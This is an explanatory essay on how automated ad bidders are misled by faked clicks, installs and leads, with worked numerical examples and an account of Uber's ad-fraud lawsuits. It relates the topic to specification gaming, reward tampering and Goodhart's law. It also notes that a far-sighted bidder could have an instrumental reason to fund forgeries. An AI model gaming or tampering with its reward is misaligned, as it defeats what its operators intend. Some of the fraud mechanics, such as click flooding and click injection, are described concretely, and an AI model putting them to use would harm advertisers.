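# Learning systems that chase faked rewards, studied through automated ad bidding

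## How automated ad bidding learns, and who gains from fooling it

Automated bidding software sets the price an advertiser offers for each ad slot to maximize a result the advertiser has chosen, such as clicks or sales, within a budget or target cost. It learns from records of which past ads people clicked and which clicks led to a conversion, the event the advertiser counts as a success, such as an app install, a submitted form or a purchase. These recorded events are the bidder's reward signal, which training pushes it to increase. They stand in for a real outcome that logs don't record directly, usually a customer who would not have come without the ad.

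Outsiders can fake the clicks and installs that an automated bidder learns from. A website owner who earns money from ads can use software to click on them, and a firm that earns a fee per install can load an app onto a rack of phones that nobody uses. Each of these events is a faked reward, meaning a third party produced it in order to be counted and it reflects no real outcome. A bidder that learns from such events will offer more for ad space from the sources that supply them. AI researchers would call this specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective while failing to do what its designers wanted, though here someone outside the system does the faking and collects the money.

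Much advertising now runs this way. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, a guide for advertisers, reports that more than 80% of Google advertisers use automated bidding, based on internal data from March and April 2021. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta told investors that Advantage+, its suite of automated ad tools, had passed $75 billion in annualized revenue. Meta's ad revenue that quarter was $59.4 billion, so the suite accounts for a little under a third of the total. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) notes that the annualized figure was $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and that Advantage+ also automates the choice of audience, placement and budget. The figure therefore measures sales of the whole package, and the share of Meta's ads with software-set bids is probably higher. Academic papers mostly take the prevalence of automated bidding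 for granted. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026), for example, calls it "the prevalent form to manage advertising campaigns."

### One ad slot, from page load to payment

Suppose someone opens an article on a news site where the site's owner, the publisher, has left space for an ad. A supply-side platform offers that space for sale on the publisher's behalf. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), this platform may combine the reader's cookie with other data it holds about that person and share the result with an ad exchange. The exchange runs an auction among demand-side platforms, the software that buys ad space for advertisers, and the winner's ad appears on the page, all within a fraction of a second. Auctions for single ad views date from 2009, according to *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via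 Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025). Code from a measurement firm, known in the trade as a "verification" firm, often loads with the ad and records whether the ad came on screen and whether the visitor looked like a bot.

Money runs the other way, starting with the advertiser, who pays the buying platform, often through an agency. The buying platform, the exchange and the supply-side platform each keep a fee in turn, and the publisher gets what remains. The measurement firm bills separately. Adalytics, a research firm that analyzes ad logs for advertisers, reports in *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* that some brands were spending millions of dollars a year on tools meant to keep their bids away from bots. The two main vendors it examines, Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify, also sell tools to publishers.

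Most of these firms earn a percentage of spending or a fee per ad, so they earn the same whether a bot or a reader sees the ad. They still have reasons to care who sees it, since an advertiser who feels cheated may demand a refund or leave, but that loss is less certain than the fee.

Google and Meta have shortened the chain by handling both the buying and the selling of ads, and by showing ads in their own products. No outside publisher gets a share of the revenue from an ad in a Facebook feed. But Google also places ads on partner sites, which do get a share. Google lists the search partner where an ad would appear as one of the signals that shape its bids, so a partner whose visitors seem to convert well will attract higher bids.

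### The bidder's problem

According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey from Google (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), the oldest automated bidding product needed only keywords and a daily budget from the advertiser, and bought as many clicks as the budget allowed. A later product, target cost per acquisition, maximizes conversions while keeping their average cost at or below a limit the advertiser sets. Either the ad platform or a third party may run the software.

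A worked case of target-cost bidding appears in Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*. An advertiser wants as many purchases as possible at no more than $2 each. The bidder predicts how likely each click is to end in a purchase, forecasts how many clicks it would win and what it would pay at various bids, and then solves this problem:

maximize Σⱼ vⱼ xⱼ(b)

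subject to τ Σⱼ pⱼ(b) ≤ Σⱼ vⱼ xⱼ(b)

The index j labels the ad slots on offer, and b stands for the bids. For slot j, vⱼ is the predicted probability that a click leads to a conversion, xⱼ(b) is the expected number of clicks won, and pⱼ(b) is the expected payment. The target τ is in conversions per dollar, so $2 per conversion means τ = 0.5. The goal is then to get the most expected conversions while keeping total spending times 0.5 no greater than that number.

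The constraint applies to the total, so the bidder can overpay for one slot if it underpaid for another. In a toy example from Paes Leme and colleagues, a bidder that bids exactly what each item is worth to it wins two items, worth 8 together, for 7. If it raises every bid by a sixth, it also wins a third item, which brings the total value to 15 and the total cost to 15. The third item cost more than it was worth, but the average still meets the target and the total value is larger.

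In practice the software usually bids the same multiple of predicted value everywhere. For a single click the bid is m × v / τ, where m is the multiplier. A control loop raises m if recent conversions have come in under the target cost and lowers it if they have cost too much. If the multiplier stays within bounds, the average error against the target shrinks in proportion to the time elapsed. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, gives 30 minutes as a typical interval between adjustments to m, though the software computes a new bid for every auction. Rival advertisers' control loops also affect one another. Paes Leme and colleagues found that with three bidders, bids can cycle without ever settling, so a swing in what an advertiser pays is not by itself a sign of fraud.

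There is no full agreement on why advertisers favor targets of this kind. One explanation, given in both *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) and the Paes Leme paper, is that a target is easy to check. The advertiser adds up spending and conversions and compares their ratio with the target, without estimating what would have happened under other bids. But this check uses the same recorded conversions as the bidder, so if someone has faked them, both the bidding and the check will be wrong.

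### How the predicted conversion rate moves

Everything above depends on v, which the mathematical literature mostly takes as given. Paes Leme and colleagues assume a perfect model of v, while Aggarwal and colleagues treat it as an outside estimate, typically from a machine-learning model trained on data from many advertisers over long periods. Results on how well a bidding rule performs therefore use v as the measure of performance.

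Google outlines how its own bidding software learns. When an advertiser has little history, the software makes a starting estimate from search-query data beyond that one campaign. It then updates the estimate through Bayesian learning, giving new evidence more weight as it accumulates. This evidence includes details such as which ad text ran with which query. The software gives recent results more weight than old ones, but adjusts for how long customers take to decide. A car dealer's latest clicks therefore get less weight than a food-delivery firm's, because car buyers take longer.

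Faked conversions can raise the bids of a bidder that uses a textbook update of this type. Suppose the bidder starts with the equivalent of 200 past clicks and 4 conversions, a rate of 2%. With a target of $2 and a multiplier of 1, it bids 4 cents a click. A new site then sends 100 clicks, 10 of which convert. The estimate becomes 14 in 300, or 4.7%, and the bid rises to about 9 cents. Once the site has sent 1,000 clicks in total at the same conversion rate, the estimate is 104 in 1,200, or 8.7%, and the bid is about 17 cents.

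Now suppose that only 2 in every 100 of those clicks came from real buyers, and the site's owner faked the other 8 conversions. The advertiser's report shows a cost of $2 or less per purchase, but each real customer costs up to $8.67.

The site in this example never bills for a conversion. It sells clicks, and the fakes pay off by raising the price of the clicks that follow. Once the estimate settles near 10%, a hundred clicks can fetch $20 where they once fetched at most $4, a gain of $16 for 8 fakes. That is $2 per fake, before the intermediaries take their share. So the advertiser's own target cost sets roughly what a faked conversion is worth to the person who makes it. The true figure is lower where rival bids are weak, since the winner of a second-price auction pays only the next-highest bid, and higher where the multiplier has risen above 1. (Google's ad exchange moved in 2019 to first-price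 auctions, in which winners pay what they bid and the best bid is no longer a simple multiple of v.)

Cheap fakes also make the bidder overpay on honest sites, because the campaign appears to be beating its target and the control loop raises m in response.

### What bidders count, and who can fake it

Advertisers choose the reward signal. Google's *Bidding Basics* lists clicks, impressions (single showings of an ad) and conversions as possible goals, and other ad-buying platforms also offer viewable ads and completed videos. A display ad usually counts as viewable once half of it has been on screen for one second. Who fakes a signal, and who pays them, depends on which signal it is.

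| Signal | Who can fake it, and how | Who collects |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | A publisher, with click software or hired clickers; a rival advertiser, to drain a budget | The publisher and the intermediaries; the rival gains only by the other's loss |
| Viewable ads | A publisher that stacks ads on top of one another, or buys bot visits that scroll down the page | The publisher, per thousand ads shown |
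| Completed videos | A site or app owner who runs muted videos in players that nobody watches | The site or app owner, per view |
| Installs | An ad network or app owner, with emulated phones, or with fake clicks that claim installs already on their way | Whoever gets credit for the install, often at a fixed fee |
| Leads | Anyone who fills in forms with invented or stolen details, by bot or by hand | A lead seller who charges per form, or a site whose clicks now look more valuable |
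| Sales | A buyer with a stolen card or a plan to return the goods; an affiliate who plants a click ahead of a genuine purchase | The affiliate, on commission |

Events further down the table generally cost more to fake, because someone has to spend money to make a sale but can click an ad for almost nothing. Many advertisers still cannot train the bidder on sales alone, because they make too few. Google's *About Smart Bidding* says that some of Google's strategies rely on a minimum volume of past conversions, and a firm that sells a few dozen kitchens a year will not have enough. It can instead train the bidder on requests for a quote, which are more common but much easier to fake.

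Even a genuine sale can produce a faked reward if the wrong ad gets credit for it. The rule for assigning credit is called attribution, and its most common form gives all the credit to the last ad clicked before the conversion. If a shopper sees a video ad on Monday, clicks a search ad on Wednesday, then clicks a banner on Friday and buys, the banner's publisher gets full credit. The bidder then raises its estimate of what that publisher's slots are worth, whether or not the banner made any difference. A dishonest publisher or ad network can exploit this rule by registering a click, perhaps one the customer never made, shortly before a purchase that was going to happen anyway. The sale appears in the advertiser's accounts as usual, even though the ad did nothing to cause it.

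Google also offers "data-driven" attribution, which uses a model to estimate how much each keyword along the path contributed. Google's automated bidding then uses these estimates. A click no longer gets credit just for being last, but the model still relies on recorded clicks, which can include planted ones.

### Invalid traffic

The advertising industry uses the term "invalid traffic" for events that should not count. In a 2020 standard quoted by Adalytics, the Media Rating Council, which accredits measurement firms, defines it as traffic that fails certain quality or completeness criteria, or that otherwise "does not represent legitimate traffic that should be included in measurement counts." Google defines it as clicks or impressions, including accidental clicks, that may artificially inflate an advertiser's costs or a publisher's earnings.

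The Council divides invalid traffic by how hard it is to find. Routine filters catch general invalid traffic using lists and standard checks. This category includes visits from data centers known to produce such traffic consistently, crawlers that identify themselves, unknown browsers, and pages that a browser loaded in advance but nobody opened. Identifying sophisticated invalid traffic takes advanced analysis, corroboration from several sources, or considerable human work. Examples include bots that pose as ordinary users, automated browsing from dedicated devices, and traffic routed through intermediary machines set up to manipulate the counts.

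Neither class depends on intent. A university's research crawler that announces its name counts as general invalid traffic even though nobody has faked anything. Adalytics found in billing records that advertisers can still end up paying for such traffic. Large published figures for bots also need careful interpretation. Adalytics cites Cloudflare's estimate that bots make up over 40% of internet traffic and Imperva's that they make up almost half. Both companies sell protection against bots, and both figures include search engines' crawlers and other visits that may never load an ad.

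Filters that look for automation have little evidence to work with when a person is paid to fill in forms. Made-for-advertising sites, which exist mainly to show many ads and score well on the measures automated buyers use, can also get those scores with human visitors and ads that really appear on screen.

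## How a faked reward differs from other specification gaming

In specification gaming, a system satisfies its objective as written without doing what its designers intended. In a standard example from researchers at Google DeepMind, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which would be well off the floor once the block was on top of the blue one. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which also raised the bottom face, and earned the reward without stacking anything. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of about 60 such cases.

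"Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" blames specification gaming on the task description, not the learning algorithm. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. If the only question is whether the algorithm works, this is a good result, because the arm found a way to earn the reward. Better algorithms can make the problem worse, since they find odd solutions that weaker ones would miss.

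In the Lego case, unlike in ad fraud, nobody outside the lab had a hand in the flip or made money from it.

### Three routes to an unearned reward

In most published examples, the learner finds the flaw by itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 accounts of surprising behavior, most of them told firsthand by the scientists involved. Among the cases where learners gamed their task, it separates flawed rewards from environments that lacked a constraint the designers had assumed. A well-known example of a flawed reward, from the DeepMind collection, is a boat in a racing game that got points for hitting blocks along the course. The boat learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly, and never finished the race. The game's designers had put the blocks there for other reasons, and nobody rearranged them for the boat.

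A learner could also interfere with the machinery that produces its reward, which researchers call reward tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe two ways to do this. The learner can change the reward function, for instance by rewriting the code that computes its score, or it can distort the information about the world that the function receives. They wrote that most systems at the time could not seriously tamper with their rewards. Typical ad bidding software only sets prices, so it cannot directly edit the conversion log.

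With a faked reward, someone other than the bidder creates counterfeit events. The bidder leaves its reward function alone, and the function correctly counts every event that reaches it, including the counterfeits. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, offer a notation that covers all three situations. In state s, a corruption function C turns the true reward ṙ into the observed reward the learner receives, r̂ = C_s(ṙ). In the boat race, C inflates the score inside the loop the boat found. For an ad bidder, s would be the site, ṙ the real customers it sends and r̂ the conversions in the log.

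The 2017 paper proves that no learner is guaranteed to do well without some assumption about C. It also typically treats C as unknown but fixed. This fits a broken sensor, which keeps failing in the same way, better than a site owner, who can change the fakes.

### Goodhart's law with an opponent

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, restate it as a collapse, brought about by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They divide the causes into four. All of them can occur in advertising:

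- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest. The site with this week's best conversion rate will probably do worse next week.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range and stops tracking it at the extremes. A site where half of all clicks convert may have little in common with the sites where 2% do.
- **Causal.** The person who uses the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks the link. An advertiser who offers a gift card for filling in a form will get more forms, and perhaps no more customers.
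- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, causes the collapse.

The adversarial type has two forms, depending on whether the optimizer gave the other agent its motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call it adversarial misalignment when the agent had its own reasons and exploits the fact that someone will select on the metric. They call it a cobra effect when the optimizer creates the motive by rewarding the agent based on the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In their notation, the agent's goal changes from G_A to G_A + M_R, where M_R is the optimizer's chosen metric. The agent then looks for a cause of the metric that the optimizer overlooked, and increases that cause.

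Most ad fraud fits this "normal cobra effect." An advertiser pays for clicks because it assumes they come from interested people. Software can also generate clicks, and paying for them gives the publisher a reason to run it. A rival who clicks on a competitor's ads to drain its budget is instead a case of adversarial misalignment, because the victim doesn't pay the rival. A made-for-advertising site with human visitors comes closer to what the paper calls a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent selects hard for things that score well but does not manufacture the score.

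*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply posted online, calls the adversarial category good but extremely broad compared with the other three. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial Goodhart" differently, to mean a learner that manipulates its own proxy, with no outsider involved.

The cobra story also lacks a learner. The officials pay a bounty, but in the story they don't raise it in districts that bring in more snakes. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes "input spoofing," in which an opponent generates events, such as false product reviews, to mislead a model that learns from public data. In "active input spoofing," the victim also chooses where to collect its next data, so the opponent can set up a source that looks especially worth sampling. An automated bidder chooses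 its data this way, since it mostly learns about the slots it buys. Ad fraud is then active input spoofing in which the victim also pays for the samples, and Manheim adds that payments between agents can create or magnify any of the failures he lists.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose an advertiser has $10,000 to divide between two sites. The human site costs $50 per conversion, and all of its conversions are real. The bot-heavy site costs $20 per recorded conversion, but only 5% of its recorded conversions are real. The bidder's data include the cost per recorded conversion on each site but not the share of conversions that are real.

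With the budget split 90/10, the human site yields 180 conversions for $9,000. The bot-heavy site yields 50 for $1,000, of which 2.5 on average are real. The bidder records 230 conversions, of which an average of 182.5 are real. The table shows the same calculation for other splits.

| Budget split, human site / bot-heavy site | Recorded conversions | Real conversions | Cost per recorded conversion | Cost per real conversion |
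|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 200 | 200 | $50 | $50 |
| 90 / 10 | 230 | 182.5 | $43 | $55 |
| 50 / 50 | 350 | 112.5 | $29 | $89 |
| 0 / 100 | 500 | 25 | $20 | $400 |

Each $100 moved to the bot-heavy site adds three recorded conversions and loses 1.75 real ones. A bidder that maximizes recorded conversions will keep moving money there, and each shift will look like progress in the advertiser's report.

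A target cost can make this worse. If the advertiser had asked for conversions at $45 or less, the human site alone would have missed the target, but the 90/10 split would have met it. In the report, the bot-heavy site would appear to be why the campaign met its target, so a human manager reading it would have the same reason as the software to spend more on that site.

Whether a site with fake conversions is a bad buy depends on its price as well as the share of fakes. If 40% of the bot-heavy site's conversions were real, each real one would cost $50, the same as on the human site. Above 40%, the bidder would be right to move the money there.

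In the example, the cost per conversion stays the same however much the advertiser spends. Usually a bidder buys the best-value slots first, so as it moves money away from the human site, the slots it still buys there are cheaper per conversion on average, and it may stop well before moving the whole budget. Supply on the bot-heavy site is less limited, because the site's owner can order more visits.

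The marketer Igor Ivitskiy described a similar campaign in a 2024 talk. In *Click Fraud and Fake Leads*, he says the reported cost per registration fell to $8, against a target of $16, but the registrations were fake.

### The bidder pays the forger

When the split changes from 90/10 to 50/50, the bot-heavy site's revenue before fees rises from $1,000 to $5,000, and the number of fakes rises from 47.5 to 237.5. If each fake costs $2 to make, the owner spends an extra $380 to bring in an extra $4,000. The owner can put some of that profit into better fakes, whereas the boat's repeated hits did not increase the number of blocks.

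*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, describes a self-reinforcing loop in which an ad-placement algorithm shows popular ads in larger type. The larger type brings more clicks, so a brief burst of popularity can become permanent dominance. Faked conversions also create a loop, but the person faking them earns money each time it repeats and has every reason to keep it going, while the readers who click on the larger ads have nothing to gain from theirs.

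The same paper observes that a reward function is usually static and cannot respond when a learner tries to game it. It suggests making the reward function an agent that looks for cases that the learner rates as high reward but a human would not. In ad fraud, the source of the reward already responds, but it works against the advertiser.

Site owners can adapt without knowing anything about the bidding algorithm, because they can watch their own income. They can buy more of a certain kind of traffic if it starts to earn more per thousand ads, and try another kind if the income stops. They also have to keep their numbers plausible. According to *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), a monograph on ad auctions, fake clicks usually come with fake ad views, so that the ratio of clicks to views looks reasonable in reports. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered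 Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning*, a survey by Tang and Yu (2022), describes coalitions of publishers that share the devices they use for clicking. Sharing lowers the cost of an attack and makes it harder to link a device to a particular publisher. The survey also describes attackers who use both hired people and bots to raise conversion rates and earn commission.

The line between an outsider's forgery and the learner's own tampering is blurred because the fakes respond to payment. In their 2019 paper on tampering, Everitt and colleagues say a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. A bidder's payments meet both conditions, since higher bids on the bot-heavy site lead its owner to produce more fakes, and the fakes raise the recorded total. Standard bidding software doesn't forecast how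 publishers will react to its bids, so it funds the forgery without planning to. Software that planned months ahead and could predict those reactions would have a reason to fund it deliberately.

### Fraud, poisoned data or a bad objective

Security researchers would mostly classify faked rewards as fraud or data poisoning, and their definitions fit. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Its taxonomy excludes failures caused by design flaws when there is no adversary. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, lists poisoning among intentional failures and reward hacking, a near-synonym for specification gaming, among unintended ones. It also notes that an attacker can poison data without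 breaking into anything, and gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, where any user could feed it bad material. Similarly, a fake lead arrives through the same web form as a real one.

Other lists make the same distinction. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments, treats reward gaming and robustness to adversaries as separate problems. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also separates intentional poisoning from unintentional reward hacking. Tang and Yu, who write specifically about ad auctions, put fraud under security. They use the heading of robustness for a different problem, bias in a bidder's historical auction records.

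On this view, the bidder worked as intended. Google says some of its bidding strategies are meant to get as many conversions as possible at a fixed budget, and the software in the worked example did that. Without the forger, the advertiser would have had 200 real conversions for the same money. The natural remedies are then the same as for other frauds, such as better detection, refunds and lawsuits.

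The opposing view is that an objective that counts forgeable events was wrong from the start. Krakovna and colleagues include false assumptions among the causes of specification gaming, and note that designers often don't realize they have made them. Their hypothetical example is a traffic-routing system whose designers assumed that the road network's software had no security holes. An advertiser who tells a bidder to maximize completed forms likewise assumes that the people who complete them want the product, and that assumption is unsound even if a third party is the one who exploits it.

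The poisoning label also fits badly in one respect. In a typical poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts the training data, and the model then makes wrong predictions about ordinary cases. One experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite added malicious records to data used to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Poisoning 8% of the records changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half the patients, who were presumably no different from before. The bidder in the worked example, however, correctly predicts that clicks from the bot-heavy site will lead to recorded conversions, because the owner keeps supplying them. The fault is in its objective, since those recorded conversions no longer represent customers.

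A formal definition can test the point. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with a base policy, some reasonable way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here J is the expected return, R the true reward, π the optimized policy and π_base the base policy. The base in this example is the campaign before the bot-heavy site appeared, when every recorded conversion was real and so the proxy matched the true reward. Moving to a 50/50 split raises recorded conversions from 200 to 350 but cuts real ones from 200 to 112.5. This counts as reward hacking under the definition, regardless of who caused the drop.

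It depends on the choice of base, though. With the 90/10 split as the base, recorded and real conversions correlate strongly across individual clicks, at about 0.89 if conversions are rare, because most recorded conversions are real. An advertiser who checked a random sample of leads would find that 79% were genuine and might reasonably trust the signal. But the bidder uses the signal to choose between sites, and the site with more recorded conversions per dollar has fewer real ones.

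Defenders of the fraud label can reply that by this standard almost every objective is bad. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, across all randomized policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, giving the same reward whatever happens. If every useful proxy is hackable, an advertiser learns little from hearing that form submissions are hackable.

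But the theorem doesn't make all proxies equally easy to exploit. Suppose the advertiser in the example counted only leads that a salesperson had confirmed. The bot-heavy site would then cost $400 per counted conversion, compared with $50 on the human site, and the same bidder would shift its spending to the human site. This assumes that nobody fakes the confirmation and that there are enough confirmed leads to learn from, and either assumption can fail. Still, either changing the objective or removing the forger can be enough to stop the loss.

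The loss in the example therefore needed both a forger and an objective that counted the forgeries. Firms that sell fraud protection tend to describe such losses as both fraud and the result of a bad objective. ClickCease, one such vendor, writes that the ad network is "functioning precisely as designed" while its goal differs from the advertiser's. The label still affects who pays. Calling the loss fraud makes the forger responsible, and perhaps a platform that owes a refund, while calling it a bad objective makes whoever chose the conversion event responsible, usually the advertiser.

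The term "specification gaming" applies when faked rewards change what the automated bidder does. If an advertiser pays a fixed fee for installs that never happened and no software learned from them, that is fraud, and the idea of a misled optimizer doesn't help explain it. A court can decide a claim over faked installs, such as Uber's, without considering how they affected anyone's bids.

### Four questions for each case

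Whether a given case belongs here depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Did someone fake the signal, and if so, who?
2. Did the fakes enter the data that a bidder learned from?
3. Did spending move toward their source as a result?
4. Did the real outcome fail to follow?

The first question rules out accidents. A thumb slipping on a phone screen or a badly placed button can cause a worthless click, but that click isn't faked unless the publisher misplaced the button on purpose. Identifying the faker also shows whether they received the bidder's money. If a rival made the clicks to drain the bidder's budget, the money went to someone else.

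Billing records alone aren't enough to answer the second question. A platform might refund a click after its model has learned from it, or charge for a click that it left out of training. An advertiser who gets a refund for fake leads may still have a bidder that favors the site they came from, unless someone also removes the fake conversions from the bidder's data.

The third is usually the hardest to establish from outside. Spending on a site can rise because a competitor left the auction or the advertiser raised its budget. Good evidence would compare the bidder's allocation before and after the fakes arrived, or compare it with that of a similar campaign that never received them. Heavy spending on bots is weaker evidence, because a bidder can buy bad traffic at a steady rate without having learned to prefer it.

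For the fourth, someone has to measure customers or sales separately from the signal the bidder used. A high share of fakes is not enough, because ad space on a cheap site with many fakes can still be worth buying. A sale in the accounts is not enough either if the customer would have bought without the ad.

A case can pass some of these tests and fail others. If the faked events never reached a bidder's data, the case is plain fraud. If they reached the data but spending did not move, the data was poisoned but the bidder withstood it, whether through a safeguard or by luck. If nobody faked anything, but spending moved toward a high-scoring source and the customers never came, the bidder gamed its specification in the older sense, as the robot arm did.

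## Court cases on faked installs and faked audiences

Lawsuits are good evidence of who faked a signal, because a court can make companies hand over emails and click logs. They are less useful for learning how bidding software responded, since that rarely matters to a claim for damages. Most of the cases below also ended in settlements, so many of their details remain allegations by plaintiffs seeking damages. Only the criminal case against Aleksandr Zhukov, who ran the scheme known as Methbot, produced a jury verdict.

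### How a fake click earns a fee for a real rider

From 2015 Uber bought mobile ads through Fetch, a London agency owned by the advertising group Dentsu, to get more people to install its app. Fetch hired ad networks, which bought space from the owners of apps and websites. A separate company, TUNE, matched installs to clicks and credited whoever had placed the last ad clicked.

Kevin Frisch, who ran Uber's advertising for new riders, described at an industry conference how a network could exploit this rule. In click flooding, the network registers clicks on a great many phones whose owners never clicked on anything. According to a report of the talk reposted by Wytlabs, a marketing firm, the network then waits for some of those people to install Uber on their own. Because its click is the last one on record, the network gets credit for the install.

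Suppose a network fakes clicks from a million phones, and one owner in 200 installs Uber over the next few weeks for reasons of their own. If the network gets credit for all 5,000 installs at $20 each, a fee Frisch used as an example, it earns $100,000 for installs it didn't cause.

Click injection is more precisely targeted. For example, a battery-saving app might run in the background on an Android phone and watch for someone searching for Uber in the app store. Frisch said the app would fire a click as soon as the person typed the R in "Uber", just before the install.

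The riders are real in both schemes, so checking that a rider exists will not expose the fraud. This holds whether Uber paid per install, as the court papers describe, or only when a new rider took a first trip and paid with a credit card, as Frisch said.

### Uber and its agency

Uber sued the ad agency Fetch in federal court in September 2017. Uber had paid Fetch $82.5 million between 2015 and March 2017, according to court documents cited in *Uber sues Dentsu's Fetch Media for 'fake clicks'* (Parker, 2017). It sought at least $50 million in damages, according to a Reuters report in The Independent. The complaint, quoted in Mumbrella's *Uber sues Dentsu agency over allegations of fraud and negligence*, alleged that Fetch had let networks take credit for installs that "would have happened regardless of advertising." Uber also alleged that Fetch had bought ads nobody could see and space on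 sites that did not exist.

Fetch denied all this. It told Marketing-Interactive that Uber had stopped paying invoices for the work of more than 50 small suppliers, and had raised fraud only after months of non-payment. In court papers, Fetch also said its work had helped Uber register more than 35 million riders, which it treated as proof that the ads worked. Uber said many of those riders would have come anyway, and the number of credited installs can't show whether they would have.

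In December 2017 Uber withdrew the federal suit, and The Register (2018) reported that it meant to pursue the claim in state court instead. Fetch sued Uber in federal court early in January, but a judge put that suit on hold because it duplicated the state case, according to Courthouse News' *More Uber Disputes*. The two companies later reached a settlement, which the state court approved, according to a brief filed by another of Uber's opponents. The brief gives no sum, and such a settlement leaves open whether Fetch did anything wrong. Trade coverage often says incorrectly that Uber had already dropped its claim against Fetch.

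### Phunware and the destroyed logs

Phunware, one of the networks Fetch had hired, sued Uber on September 26, 2017. Marketing Dive reported that Phunware wanted $3.09 million for unpaid work. Uber answered in November with a cross-complaint against both Phunware and Fetch. In July 2019 Uber filed an amended version that accused Phunware of fraud and four individuals of racketeering as well.

The amended complaint has the most detailed account of click flooding in any of Uber's suits. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber’s Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, a trade report on the filing, Uber alleged that the scheme had cost it $17 million. Uber also said two Phunware employees had investigated internally and found that "most of" the Uber installs credited to the company were fraudulent and came from click flooding. It quoted an October 2016 email in which one employee told another it was time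 to "spin some more BS to Uber to keep the lights on."

Uber also alleged that Phunware had hidden where the ads ran. A script picked an app's name at random from a prepared list and entered it as the placement. In one example, the reports showed clicks from the game *Temple Run 2*, but the ad had run on a pornography search site that sent visitors straight to the app store. Much of the traffic allegedly came from automatic redirects like this one, so the visitor had not clicked on an ad.

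These claims never reached a trial. On August 12, 2020, the court granted Uber's motion for sanctions and struck out both Phunware's complaint and its answer to Uber's claims. Reed Smith, the law firm that represented Uber, says the court did this and issued a default judgment because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including the files of an employee whistleblower and the logs that showed where it had placed the ads. The judgment was a penalty for what happened to the evidence, and the court had not determined how many installs were fraudulent.

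Uber and Phunware settled in October 2020. Under their *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020), Uber was to receive $6 million, including $1.5 million from insurers on behalf of the four individuals. All parties denied wrongdoing. Phunware made its last payment in September 2021, and the court dismissed Uber's complaint for good on October 13, according to Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice to investors. Phunware also gave up its $3.09 million claim, so the settlement was worth about $9 million to Uber, a little over half of the $17 million it had alleged.

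### The suit against five networks

In June 2019 Uber sued five more of Fetch's networks: Hydrane, BidMotion, Taptica, YouAppi and AdAction Interactive. It also sued 100 defendants whose names it did not know. AdExchanger's *Is Uber’s New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* takes these to be the small publishers that supplied the networks' traffic. If so, Uber could not identify the defendants most likely to have produced the fake clicks.

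AdExchanger reports that the five networks had together received $70 million, which is hard to reconcile with the other filings. Adding the $17 million in dispute with Phunware gives $87 million, more than Uber said it had paid Fetch for the entire campaign. The $70 million probably covers the whole campaign, since YouAppi's lawyers described the alleged harm in both suits as a portion of $70 to $80 million in fees. Either way, the $70 million is what Uber spent, and only some of it went on fakes.

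Uber's evidence came from mismatched or incomplete records. YouAppi's reports showed a flashlight app with 55,430 clicks a day on Uber's ads, but the app had only 54,735 daily users. BidMotion and Hydrane said they had bought most of their ads from exchanges such as MoPub, but MoPub told Uber it was "unaware of any such purchases." For most of their in-app clicks, YouAppi, Taptica and AdAction had not passed on the code that identifies a phone. Without that code, TUNE has to match clicks to installs by probability, a method Uber called much easier to fool.

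YouAppi (2020) replied in a brief that TUNE tracked the clicks and awarded the credit, that Fetch wrote the reports, and that YouAppi never saw them. It added that the figures for daily users came from a third party. It also said that mobile websites cannot supply the missing codes and that Uber had agreed to the other method.

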